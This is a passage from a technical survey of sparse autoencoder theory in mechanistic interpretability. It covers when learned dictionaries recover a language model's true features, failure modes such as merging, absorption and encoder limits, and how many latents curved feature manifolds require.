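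- Any group of up to 2s features has links to at least as many columns as it has members, because the features are linearly independent and lie in the span of those columns.
- Any group of up to s features has links to at most 2s − 1 columns, because one set of k columns covers the whole group.

Peng and colleagues prove that these facts are enough for groups of every size. If they were not, there would be a smallest group C with too few columns. It would have at least 2s + 1 members and exactly one column too few, so after removing one member we could give each of the others its own column. This assignment lets us join the members of C into a tree in which every edge has its own column, linked to the features at both ends. The tree contains a smaller tree with 2s edges and 2s + 1 features. We can colour these features black and white so that every edge joins the two colours, and one colour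 then has at most s features. Every edge touches a feature of that colour, so those features link to at least 2s columns, which contradicts the second fact. Peng and colleagues also provide a version of their proofs for the proof checker Lean.

A separate theorem in the paper gives a stronger bound when the rival is much smaller. The p true features have p(m−1) free directions in total. A rival with q columns has q(m−1), plus k − 1 free proportions for each feature it has to reproduce. For almost every dictionary, the rival needs at least as much freedom as the original:

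k ≥ 1 + (m−1)(p−q)/p

With m = 2304, a rival dictionary that omits 10% of the features needs at least 232 active columns per token, while the true dictionary needs s = 80. If the rival omits less than about 7% of the features, the bound of 2s = 160 is stronger.

All of this assumes that the autoencoder reproduces the activations exactly, which no autoencoder does. For dictionaries that are too small and reproduce the activations only approximately, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker "recovery principle" about the most common features.

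### Parents and children

Language is full of features that fire only when a more general one does, such as "lion" and "starts with L". Such pairs violate richness, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one. If feature j fires only when feature i does, then for any λ ≥ 0

x_i d_i + x_j d_j = (x_i + λx_j)d_i + x_j(d_j − λd_i)

The right side has the same number of active features and no negative strengths, but a different direction for feature j. If the features are perpendicular and λ = 1, the new direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one. A method given the distribution of the strengths might rule out the second version, but an autoencoder doesn't have this information. Peng and colleagues point out that both features still fire on exactly the same inputs as before. The change therefore doesn't affect a researcher who only wants to know when a feature is present,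 but someone who steers a model by adding the feature's direction to activations may add the wrong direction.

The exception is probably common. Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 parent–child pairs in a 131,072-latent autoencoder trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model.

### A known dictionary with undetermined codes

In the triangle, one activation can have two sparse codes if strengths may be negative. With other dictionaries this happens even when all strengths are positive. Consider four columns in one plane:

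(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, 0.89)

The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two features, each at strength 1, and also the sum of the last two, each at strength 0.75. Two autoencoders could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct equally well but activate different latents.

Theorem 3.2 of Nelson and colleagues generalises this example. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder with at most s active latents has a continuous alternative with the same sparsity and the same guaranteed error. The alternative activates different latents on some inputs, unless the four problem columns go unused. The theorem doesn't prove the abstract's claim that trained autoencoders are "highly unstable", because all the columns of the constructed dictionary lie in an s-dimensional subspace. With s = 40, such a dictionary couldn't reconstruct much of a 768-dimensional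 activation.

Restricted isometry excludes these cases, but it is a condition on every set of 2s columns. Nelson and colleagues relax it to the sets that the data actually produce. Draw two activations at random and let S be the set of latents active on at least one of them. Their approximate restricted isometry condition is

(1−δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1+δ)‖v‖²

for every v whose nonzero entries lie in S. Garfinkle and Hillar had already shown that a dictionary can be recoverable even if some sets of columns are dependent, as long as the wrong combinations never occur.

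In Theorem 3.6, Nelson and colleagues consider two autoencoders that satisfy this condition with δ < 1 and reconstruct every activation to within ε. Each latent must be the only overlap between two active sets that occur in the data, and the codes on each active set must fill a positive volume. If ε is small enough, the two autoencoders have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign. Matched columns are at most 2ρ apart, where

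ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√s ε/(ζ√(1−δ)), α = √(1 − (2δ/(1+δ))²)

Here ζ measures how far a batch of s codes with the same active set is from being linearly dependent. The batch must also share an active set in the second autoencoder. The original proof overlooked this requirement, and Nelson and colleagues found the gap when they formalised the proof in Lean. Hillar and Sommer need so many activations because of this same step. The repaired theorem assumes the positive volume, which guarantees that a suitable batch exists.

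The theorem applies only if ρ ≤ √(1−δ)/4. In the most favourable case, δ is zero and ζ is as large as the codes themselves. For activations of length one and s = 40, ε must then be below 1/(24√40), or 0.0066. The autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M have an average squared error of 0.15 to 0.18, which is a typical error of about 0.4. This is some 60 times too large, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. The condition may be stricter than necessary, because in the best synthetic test different runs produced almost identical dictionaries even though the typical error of 0.03 was still too large for the theorem.

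### What can be checked on a trained autoencoder

A researcher who has trained an autoencoder can test some of these conditions on its latents.

| Condition | Can a researcher check it? |
|---|---|
| Restricted isometry for all sets of 2s latents | Not in practice |
| Restricted isometry for active sets that occur in the data | Yes, on a sample of pairs |
| Each latent is the only overlap of two active sets | Yes, by counting |
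| Codes on each active set fill a positive volume | Hardly ever |
| Every combination of s features occurs | No |
| Small reconstruction error on every activation | Yes, on a sample |

The first condition is NP-hard to verify in general. It holds if no two latents have an absolute cosine above 1/(2s−1), which is quick to check. For s = 40 this limit is 0.013, but any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, so no autoencoder of this size can pass. The test can succeed only for s up to 15. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) proves that codes are unique if each decoder direction has only a few nonzero entries, suitably spread out. But verifying the spread is also NP-hard, and the paper warns against reading the theorem as a certificate for its trained models.

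The approximate condition is much easier to test. It holds for a sampled set S if every eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the latents in S lies between 1−δ and 1+δ. Nelson and colleagues report the average squared deviation of these eigenvalues from 1, using the 80 latents with the largest encoder outputs on a single activation as a stand-in for a difficult pair. The average is 0.18 for a standard TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M and 0.11 with a training penalty, compared with 0.10 for random directions. However, the theorem depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1, and a single eigenvalue of zero, which would mean that the latents in S are linearly dependent, adds only 1/80 = 0.0125 to the average. Computing the smallest eigenvalue of an 80 × 80 matrix is fast, so anyone with the trained weights could check for linear dependence in the pairs they sample.

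The volume condition cannot be met in practice because it requires at least 40 activations with exactly the same 40 active latents. There are about 10⁹⁶ possible sets of 40 latents, and most sets that occur in training probably occur only once.

None of these checks requires knowing the true dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that if a proposed solution satisfies their assumptions, every other solution that fits equally well must be close to it. That includes the true dictionary, if it has the assumed size and sparsity.

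This proviso fails when two features always fire together. An autoencoder that merges them has a smaller dictionary and activates fewer features at a time. The merged dictionary can pass every check in the table and come out the same in every run. More text from the same source won't separate the two features, but text in which one occurs without the other can.

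## What the autoencoder's own objective fails to recover

A sparse autoencoder can miss features even when the activations determine them and training data is unlimited. Its loss may be lower for directions other than the features, its training may stop at a poor solution, and its encoder may be too simple to work out which features are active. A different method could avoid all three problems. Most theorems about these problems concern the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution of activations, so they apply to unlimited data and don't give the error at a finite N.

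### The true features as a minimum of the loss

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* derives conditions under which the true dictionary minimises the loss. It assumes noiseless activations y = Dx with nonnegative strengths that are independent and identically distributed. The autoencoder has one matrix W for both of its parts, no offsets and no sparsity penalty:

z = ReLU(Wy), ŷ = Wᵀz

According to Theorem 1, W = Dᵀ is a minimiser if there are at least p latents and the features that interfere with each other form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or triangles. But the proof shows only that the reconstruction errors average to zero, which doesn't guarantee a minimum.

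For opposite pairs, the conclusion still holds because W = Dᵀ reconstructs every activation exactly. For the triangle, it is wrong if features can fire together, because interference halves the recovered strengths of two equally active features and larger weights partly correct this. For example, if each feature is active half the time at strength 1, independently of the others, increasing all weights by 10% lowers the loss by a fifth.

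### Shrinking and vanishing

The codes can be wrong even when the weights are right. In one of the paper's examples, feature 1 is alone on one axis, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. When their strengths are 0.5, 1 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The paper calls this feature shrinking. In its example of feature vanishing, the triangle's features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0.

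Most of the information lost in these failures was never in the activation, although the paper attributes the failures to the autoencoder. Opposite features at strengths 1 and 0.8 produce the same activation as strengths 0.2 and 0, so no method can tell the two apart. In the triangle, subtracting 0.3 from all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so the sparsest code that fits is 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The encoder causes only the difference between this code and 0.3, 0 and 0. The decoder directions are exactly right in both examples.

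### Extreme sparsity

Theorem 2 of the paper shows that W = Dᵀ is optimal and gives the correct codes if the firing rate θ approaches zero and no two features have a positive inner product. Nearly every nonzero activation then contains a single feature, and ReLU removes all the interference, as in the triangle.

Both conditions are far from the usual picture of a language model. The sparsity condition requires pθ to be well below one, so most tokens would have no active feature at all. The condition on inner products allows at most 2m features in m dimensions, which is 4,608 for m = 2304. It excludes even the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. (A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 avoids this limit, because a feature that is active alone always has the largest inner product with the activation.)

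According to Theorem 3, the solution is unique when there are exactly p latents. The proof covers two perpendicular features but gives no argument for extending the result to all dictionaries. The result fails for the four features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If we rotate all four by 45° and use the rotated vectors as weights, the autoencoder still reconstructs every point of the plane exactly, but no latent has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature.

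The same construction works in any dimension m. A ReLU autoencoder with no penalty can use any m perpendicular unit vectors and their opposites as the directions of its 2m latents. Its loss is then zero whatever the features are, and about m latents are active on every token. An L1 penalty, a TopK limit or another constraint has to rule out these solutions.

The paper also reports on autoencoders trained on 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them. This trend is in the direction Theorem 2 predicts, though the theorem's condition on inner products can't hold with 200 features.

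### Reweighting the loss

The proposed remedy starts from the difference between errors in activations and errors in codes. Let e = x − z be the error in the code. If W = Dᵀ, then

‖y − ŷ‖² = ‖De‖² = ‖e‖² + eᵀ(DᵀD − I)e

The last term comes from interference between features. When it is negative, the reconstruction makes the code look better than it is. The paper therefore multiplies the error in each coordinate of the activation by a weight, which should be smaller where many features overlap. This overlap can't be observed directly, so the paper bases the weights on variance instead.

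On Pythia-160M, the reweighted loss raised an automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. The score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent is active, so a higher score isn't direct evidence of recovery. Reweighting also can't fix the shrinking example, because the reconstruction error there is already zero and stays zero under any weights.

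### Merging, splitting and absorption

Researchers have named three common mismatches between latents and features. In merging, one latent represents several features. In splitting, several latents each cover part of one feature. In absorption, the latent for a general feature fails to activate on some tokens because a more specific latent represents that feature's direction there instead.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that the population objective already rewards all three. Its analysis assumes positive strengths along fixed directions and measures how much of the unexplained activation projects above a sparsity threshold. A single latent with an L1 penalty shows why this quantity matters. If its direction v has length one, its best strength on activation y is v·y − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Using the latent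 lowers the loss by

(max{0, v·y − λ/2})²

Suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1 and λ = 0.4. Each fires alone on a share q of tokens, and they fire together on a share r. A latent along either feature lowers the average loss by 0.64(q + r), while a latent halfway between them lowers it by 0.51q + 1.47r. The halfway latent therefore lowers the loss more when r exceeds about 0.15q. So an autoencoder with few latents to spare can lower its loss by merging features that often fire separately.

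With more latents, splitting a feature can also lower the loss. If a feature always occurs with one of two others, one latent for each combination gives a lower loss than separate latents for the parts, but the shared feature then has no latent of its own. The ICML paper treats merging and splitting as properties of the objective. It attributes absorption to the order in which latents form, because each latent changes what remains for the others to reconstruct. Different random seeds can change this order and so produce different dictionaries.

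Lemma 4.1 of *C²R* (2026) compares absorption with the correct decomposition at equal reconstruction. If a general feature has strength x₁ and a specific, perpendicular one has strength x₂, a single latent for the combination, as in the "lion" example, incurs a smaller L1 penalty, proportional to √(x₁² + x₂²) instead of x₁ + x₂. Under TopK, using a single latent also allows another latent to be active. *C²R* concludes that both kinds of sparsity favour splitting and absorption, and adds a penalty computed across the activations in a batch to counteract this.

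How far the lemma reaches depends on how the two strengths vary. A latent has one fixed direction, so it can replace both features exactly only if their ratio is constant. An L1 penalty rewards partial absorption as well. If x₁ is always at least c times x₂, the specific latent can point along d₂ + c·d₁, leaving x₁ − c·x₂ for the general latent. The saving is

λx₂(1 + c − √(1 + c²))

which is positive for every c > 0. Under TopK, partial absorption saves nothing as long as both latents stay active.

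Training doesn't necessarily reach a solution just because it has a lower loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tested nested features, where theory predicted merging, and found no merging even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The autoencoders didn't find the true features either. Only 44 of 200 runs matched even one true feature with a cosine above 0.95, and the codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones.

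The ICML paper also distinguishes finding a feature's direction from finding the tokens on which it is active. Success at one doesn't generally imply success at the other. In the vanishing example, the autoencoder has the right directions but the wrong pattern of activity. When a feature fires only if a more general one does, the autoencoder can match the feature's activity without finding its direction. The two kinds of recovery coincide under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each token.

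### Spurious minima

Gradient descent can also stop at a suboptimal solution. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies this for noiseless activations with extremely sparse features. Its framework lets the encoder and decoder have different weights, and covers autoencoders and related methods such as transcoders, which predict one layer's activations from another's.

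Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, two latents and TopK with k = 1. Suppose latent 1 has the larger encoder output for both features. Only latent 1 is then ever active, and its best decoder direction is a weighted average of the two features. Latent 2 is dead, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. A small change in the weights doesn't change which latent is active. They conclude that this is a local minimum and call it feature absorption, though in the terms used above it is merging.

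The conclusion needs a further condition, because the loss is smooth while latent 1 remains the selected latent, but a smooth region need not contain a minimum. It does contain one if the two features have a positive inner product. If they are perpendicular and one contributes more to the loss, the loss keeps falling as latent 1 turns away from the weaker feature. The autoencoder then loses the weaker feature instead of merging it with the stronger one, and latent 2 can still remain dead. Theorem 4.7 is therefore false for perpendicular features with unequal weights, since under the theorem such a minimum exists for every achievable pattern of shared latents.

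The example still explains why restarting dead latents can help. A latent with new weights may activate on the missing feature, and gradient descent can then improve those weights.

Tang and colleagues also show that, under extreme sparsity, the leading part of the loss vanishes if and only if the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs each feature on its own. With ReLU, the four directions turned by 45° meet this condition, so achieving the best loss doesn't guarantee recovery. They give no convergence or sample-size result.

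### What the encoder cannot infer

Even when the dictionary is known, an encoder made of one linear map followed by ReLU can't exactly recover every sparse code if p > m. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, assuming noiseless activations, restricted isometry and codes with up to s active features, where s is at least 2. A slower method could recover these codes, and they call the encoder's shortfall the amortisation gap.

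The proof uses the p × p matrix G = WD, whose entry g_ij is the response of latent i to feature j:

1. When feature i is active alone at strength 1, latent i must equal 1, so g_ii = 1.
2. When features i and j are both active at strength 1, latent i must still equal 1, so g_ij = 0.
3. G is therefore the identity matrix, which has rank p. But every activation has only m numbers, so G has rank at most m.

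In the triangle with W = Dᵀ, g_ij is −½ instead of 0, so the strengths are wrong when two features are active.

The theorem doesn't involve N. It concerns exact recovery of all possible codes, so the error might be tiny on most of them. O'Neill and colleagues use this to reconcile the theorem with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover codes. Those proofs assume random codes and weights that start near the true dictionary, and they guarantee recovery only with high probability. In an experiment with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, 20 of them active, encoders with a hidden layer learned to predict known codes better than the standard encoder did.

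### How many features a linear readout can separate

The size of these errors depends on how many dimensions the features have to share. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider noiseless activations with up to s active features and strengths between −1 and 1. They want one linear probe per feature that reads its strength to within ε for every such code. They prove that the required number of dimensions m is at least of order

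(s²/log s) · log(p/s)

and that order s² log p is enough, for a fixed ε. A nonlinear method needs only order s log(p/s). These are limits on reading a known dictionary, so sample size plays no part.

Random directions prove that s² log p is enough. If every inner product between different features is below ε/s in size, then s active features can disturb a reading by at most ε. The lower bound has to cover probes that differ from the features, and its proof takes four steps:

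1. The matrix of probe responses has rank at most m. A matrix with such low rank and values near 1 on the diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere.
2. The same is true of every large enough subset of features, so each of these subsets contains an interfering pair.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then shows that some probe responds to at least 2s other features.
4. At least s of those responses have the same sign. When these s features fire together, the error exceeds ε.

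Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to probes with an offset and an activation function, as in an autoencoder's encoder. These additions barely help. But the theorem also requires p to be above 5s³/ε², which is about 10 million features for s = 80 and ε = ½, so the lower bound doesn't cover the example with p = 16,384.

Step 4 relies on an especially bad combination of features, which may never occur in text. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, studies a fixed set of active features with random directions and asks for a reading that is accurate with probability 1 − δ. Without noise, it is enough that

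m ≥ (2s/ε²) · log(2p/δ)

which grows with s instead of s². The two results don't conflict, because Garg and colleagues require one dictionary to work for every combination while Vompa allows rare failures. The table shows the difference for m = 2304, p = 16,384, ε = ½ and δ = 1%.

| Method and requirement | Order of m | Active features allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, every code | s² log p | 3 |
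| Linear, a typical code | s log p | 19 |
| Nonlinear, every code | s log(p/s) | about 750, with the unknown constant set to one |

These conditions are sufficient, but they require all 16,384 readings to be accurate, and an autoencoder may need less. With 80 active features of equal strength and random directions, interference has a standard deviation of √(80/2304), or 0.19. If we approximate it as Gaussian, choosing the 80 largest readings gets about 77 of the 80 right. But a feature at half the strength of the others would usually be left out. The encoder's limits therefore affect weak features most, and these also need the most activations.

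A probe can also point in a different direction from the feature it detects. For the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) each have a dot product of 1 with their own feature and 0 with the other, but a cosine of only 0.8 with their own feature. Garg and colleagues show that, in high dimensions, a feature and its probe can be almost perpendicular. An encoder direction that doesn't match a feature therefore doesn't mean that recovery failed, and tests of recovery should use the decoder.

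### An algorithm with a recovery guarantee

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* analyses a particular training algorithm instead of the minimum of a loss. The practical version adjusts each latent's offset until the latent is active on a chosen share of tokens. For the proof, the paper fixes one negative offset for all latents and makes their outputs so small that they don't affect each other. Each training step then moves a latent's weights toward a weighted sum of the activations, with most weight on those that activate it strongly, and rescales the result to length one. A latent that starts slightly closer to one feature than to the rest responds more to that feature's tokens, which moves its weights closer still.

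The paper proves that, under certain conditions, every feature ends up with at least one latent arbitrarily close to it. The features must be random Gaussian directions, the activations must be noiseless, and the codes must be nonnegative, with a maximum number of active features that does not grow with p. Any two features must also rarely fire together, with each active on a fraction of the other's tokens far below 1/√p.

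The co-occurrence condition is strict, with a limit of 1/128 for p = 16,384. When a general feature is active whenever a specific one is, the share is 1, so every such parent and child violate the condition. Any feature that fires on one token in 15, independently of the rest, also violates it. In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as the share approached 1/16, which is 1/√256.

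Unlike the population results, this result puts conditions on the sample itself, so it constrains finite N. The paper notes that N must be at least p, but the co-occurrence condition implies a stronger requirement. If a feature fires on n tokens in the sample and another feature is active on at least one of them, the two co-occur on at least 1/n of the first feature's firings. The condition requires this share to be far below 1/√p, so n must be far above √p, or well over 128 firings for p = 16,384. This is a requirement of the proof, not a lower bound for all methods, and an exact sample size can't be calculated because the constants are unspecified.

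These guarantees are consistent with the failures described in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, which concern codes in which interfering features fire together. This algorithm only has to find feature directions, and it does so from data in which any two features rarely fire together. It also doesn't minimise the full reconstruction loss, because each latent is updated without accounting for what the others already reconstruct. The drawback is that the autoencoder must be very wide, since some latent has to start near each feature by chance. In simulations where latents did interact, far fewer latents were enough.

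### Why a small dictionary finds common features

An autoencoder usually has fewer latents than there are features, or at least nobody knows that it has enough. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of q < p columns can still recover the most common features. Their recovery principle, Theorem 2, makes these assumptions:

- Activations are noiseless, with exactly s active features, and the true dictionary satisfies the lower half of restricted isometry.
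- Each feature fires without any given other feature on at least a fixed share ρ of its tokens.
- For every set of active features, the strengths vary freely, with a probability density between two positive constants.
- The learned dictionary satisfies the same isometry condition and also uses at most s columns per activation. Its population loss is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

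Let T(q) be the sum of the firing rates of all features except the q most common. The learned dictionary then recovers both the direction and the activity pattern of every feature j with

θ_j ≥ C·T(q)

Here C doesn't depend on p or q, but the theorem gives no value for it.

A dictionary of the q most common features makes errors only on tokens where a rarer feature fires, which are at most a share T(q) of all tokens. A dictionary that misrepresents feature j makes errors on a sizeable part of that feature's tokens, so its loss is at least of order θ_j. If θ_j is much larger than T(q), the second dictionary has a much higher loss than the first, so it can't be close to the best.

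Most of the proof deals with the possibility that the learned dictionary uses different columns on different tokens with the same s features. The isometry condition limits how much the choice of columns can change between nearby activations. Peng and colleagues can therefore find a region where the dictionary uses one set of columns for every activation, and those columns must span nearly the same subspace as the s features. The overlaps between such subspaces isolate the individual features.

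The theorem guarantees recovery of only a small number of features. If the jth most common feature has a firing rate proportional to 1/j², that number is on the order of √q, or 128 for q = 16,384 with the constant set to one. The paper's simulations recovered a much larger share.

The principle can hold alongside the merging example, where the loss favours a combined direction for two common features, because C may depend on ρ and must grow when two features rarely fire apart. The theorem also has no L1 penalty and sets the learned dictionary's limit on active columns to the correct s. With a smaller limit, merging helps because it uses fewer active columns, and Peng and colleagues suggest that much of the splitting seen in practice comes from setting this limit too low.

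Theorem 3 extends the principle to families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The activity patterns of all three can be recovered if the parent's firing rate is at least C·T(q/3), where T now counts families instead of single features. The theorem doesn't guarantee that their directions can be recovered.

*C²R*, by contrast, predicts that the parent's latent will be inactive on some tokens. The results differ partly because Theorem 3 limits the number of active columns but not their total strength, so partial absorption has no advantage under its objective. The theorem's data also allow a child to be stronger than its parent by any factor. No c > 0 then keeps x₁ − c·x₂ nonnegative on every token, so even partial absorption can't reproduce all activations exactly.

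Both theorems of Peng and colleagues concern the population loss, so they don't establish how many activations are enough. They also assume the best sparse code for each activation, while an autoencoder has to compute its codes in one step. As q approaches p, the best possible loss falls to zero, but the encoder's inference errors remain. A wide autoencoder can therefore violate the theorem's condition on the loss even if its decoder is nearly right.

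## Where activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions

Every bound so far concerns the distance between an estimate and a true dictionary D. If a network doesn't build its activations from fixed directions, there is no D and this distance is undefined. The lower bounds still apply to methods for a wider class of activations that includes the linear model, as long as the method's target equals D whenever the linear model holds. This is because the worst case over the wider class is at least as bad as the worst case over the linear model. The lower bounds may be far too low for a particular network, though, because the hard cases used to prove them all lie inside the linear model. Guarantees that a method succeeds under the linear model don't carry over to the wider class.

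### Circles for days and months

Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are independent or never occur together. To find such features, they clustered the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and looked at the principal components (the directions of greatest variance). In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on an automatic score of irreducibility.

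Larger models use such circles to compute. Mistral 7B correctly answers 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Engels and colleagues moved activations to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of each activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. They found few other interpretable features of this kind and don't know whether others are rare or their method misses them.

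Points on a circle still fit the linear model y = Dx if strengths can be negative, because each point is a sum of two perpendicular directions with strengths t·cos φ and t·sin φ. But if all angles φ are equally common, the data determine only the plane and not the two directions, as with Gaussian codes.

For weekdays, even this may overstate the problem. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the space between neighbouring days on the circle means anything, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly toward Tuesday. The paper reproduced such shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less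 than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

In the linear model, seven separate points on a ring are seven features that fire one at a time, so the data determine their directions, as they do for the triangle. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete by nature, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Curved families of features

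Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied several continuous concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, including age, temperature and colour. The activations for these concepts lie along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. An autoencoder could represent a manifold with a small fixed group of latents that spans it, which the paper calls capture. It could also use many latents that each respond to a small region of the manifold, which is called tiling.

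Five autoencoder designs, each trained on 500 million tokens, did something in between. Bhalla and colleagues picked the most useful latents for each manifold one by one, and the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the manifold of calendar years, most of the autoencoders had latents for the decade and latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year.

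Tiling can take up latents that could have represented other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as allocating a fixed number of latents among features. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a firing rate proportional to i^(−1−α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, latents accumulate on the common features, and the number of features found by an autoencoder with q latents is proportional to only q^((1+β)/(1+α)). In a simulation where only one feature was curved, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

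Michaud and colleagues don't settle whether real autoencoders behave this way. Latents on Gemma-2-2B have firing rates that fall with rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own formula this power is −(1+α), which makes α negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. Latents would then not pile up. (They do warn that the firing rates of latents may differ from those of features.)

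Their experiments with artificial features are also somewhat reassuring. On hollow spheres, where all points have the same radius, adding latents kept lowering the loss, in some cases beyond 10,000 latents. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents for a d-dimensional feature, or two per axis. A varying radius is probably more realistic. In GPT-2, the first principal component of the clusters found by Engels and colleagues tracks intensity, so the circles are really cones.

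### Covering a circle and a sphere

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many latents tiling requires. They consider a d-dimensional feature whose values fill a sphere of radius t inside its subspace. An autoencoder may use at most k latents per input and must reconstruct every value to within ε. For k < d, the number of decoder directions must be at least

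C·(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C depends on d and k but not on ε. With k = d, a basis of d directions reconstructs everything exactly.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace and can reconstruct only the points of the sphere within ε of it. These points form a band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most k·N_dir^k ways to choose up to k of the N_dir directions, so at most that many bands must together cover the whole sphere. Solving for N_dir gives the bound.

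For a circle and k = 1, each direction covers two opposite arcs. If ε is a tenth of the radius, each arc extends 5.7° to either side of its center, so 16 directions cover the circle. The table gives this number and the corresponding lower bounds for higher dimensions, calculated from exact areas.

| Feature | k = 1, 10% error | k = 1, 1% error | k = 2, 10% error | k = 2, 1% error | k = d, no error |
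|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (d = 2) | 16 | 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere (d = 3) | 200 | 20,000 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| d = 6 | 290,000 | 29 billion | 142 | 14,000 | 6 |

These numbers are for latents whose strengths can be positive or negative. With ReLU and k = 1, the numbers roughly double because each latent covers only half of its line. With k = d, only one extra latent is needed with ReLU. For example, three directions can reconstruct every point in a plane.

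The number of directions grows exponentially with d when k is fixed, but a second active latent reduces it from 290,000 to 142. The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained have 64 to 256 active latents per token. All the features on a token share these latents, but the architecture allows each feature to use more than one.

### Why an L1 penalty prefers splitting

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that the L1 penalty imposes this restriction anyway. They analyse the loss

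½‖y − D̂z‖² + λ‖z‖₁

with the best possible code z for each input. Take a circle of radius 1, λ = 0.1 and two perpendicular latents. For an activation at 45°, the best strengths are 0.61 each, and the loss is 0.131. A single latent pointing at 45° would have strength 0.9 and a loss of 0.095.

The general proof uses the residual left by the true basis. The penalty shrinks each active strength by λ, so if all d basis latents are active, the residual has length λ√d. Activating another latent lowers the loss whenever its inner product with the residual exceeds λ. This happens on some inputs for every direction in the subspace other than the basis directions, so adding a latent in any of them lowers the loss. Theorem 8 of the paper starts from the true basis plus a spare latent and rotates the spare one toward the diagonal. The loss stays flat until the spare latent begins to activate, and then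 it falls. The true basis is therefore not a minimum if the autoencoder has spare latents.

But the theorem doesn't show that training leaves the true basis, because gradient descent has no slope to follow along the flat part of the path. The paper also argues, without proof, that splitting continues until every direction on the sphere is within an angle of about λ/t of some latent. That would take on the order of (t/λ)^(d−1) latents, each active alone. The circle is a counterexample. With finely spaced latents and the best codes, a share 1 − λ/t of inputs (90% here) activates both neighbouring latents, and this share stays the same as the spacing gets finer. The L1 penalty therefore favours more latents but doesn't lead to one active latent per input.

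The incentive to split also fades quickly as latents are added. With four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, the strengths needed to reconstruct the circle exactly add up to 27% more than the radius on average. The excess falls to 5% with eight evenly spaced latents and 0.3% with 32.

In theory, splitting lowers the penalty at every radius, so it should also help when the radius varies. But Michaud and colleagues found that trained autoencoders stopped at about 2d latents in that case. A likely reason is that a latent with a fixed encoder offset fires on a wider arc at larger radii, so the arcs of neighboring latents overlap. Dalili and Mahdavi's analysis doesn't include this effect, because it fixes the radius and gives every input its best code.

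### Samples for tiles and samples for subspaces

If an autoencoder does use one latent per input, each of its N_dir directions needs at least one activation to learn from. By the coupon-collector argument, this takes about N_dir·log N_dir activations when all directions are equally likely to receive one. Dalili and Mahdavi compare this requirement with a method that estimates the feature's whole subspace from its principal components. They prove that the subspace is accurate to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, if

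N ≥ 128·d²·log(2m/δ)·t²/ε²

This grows only as d², whereas the requirement for tiles is exponential in d. They conclude that learning subspaces needs fewer activations.

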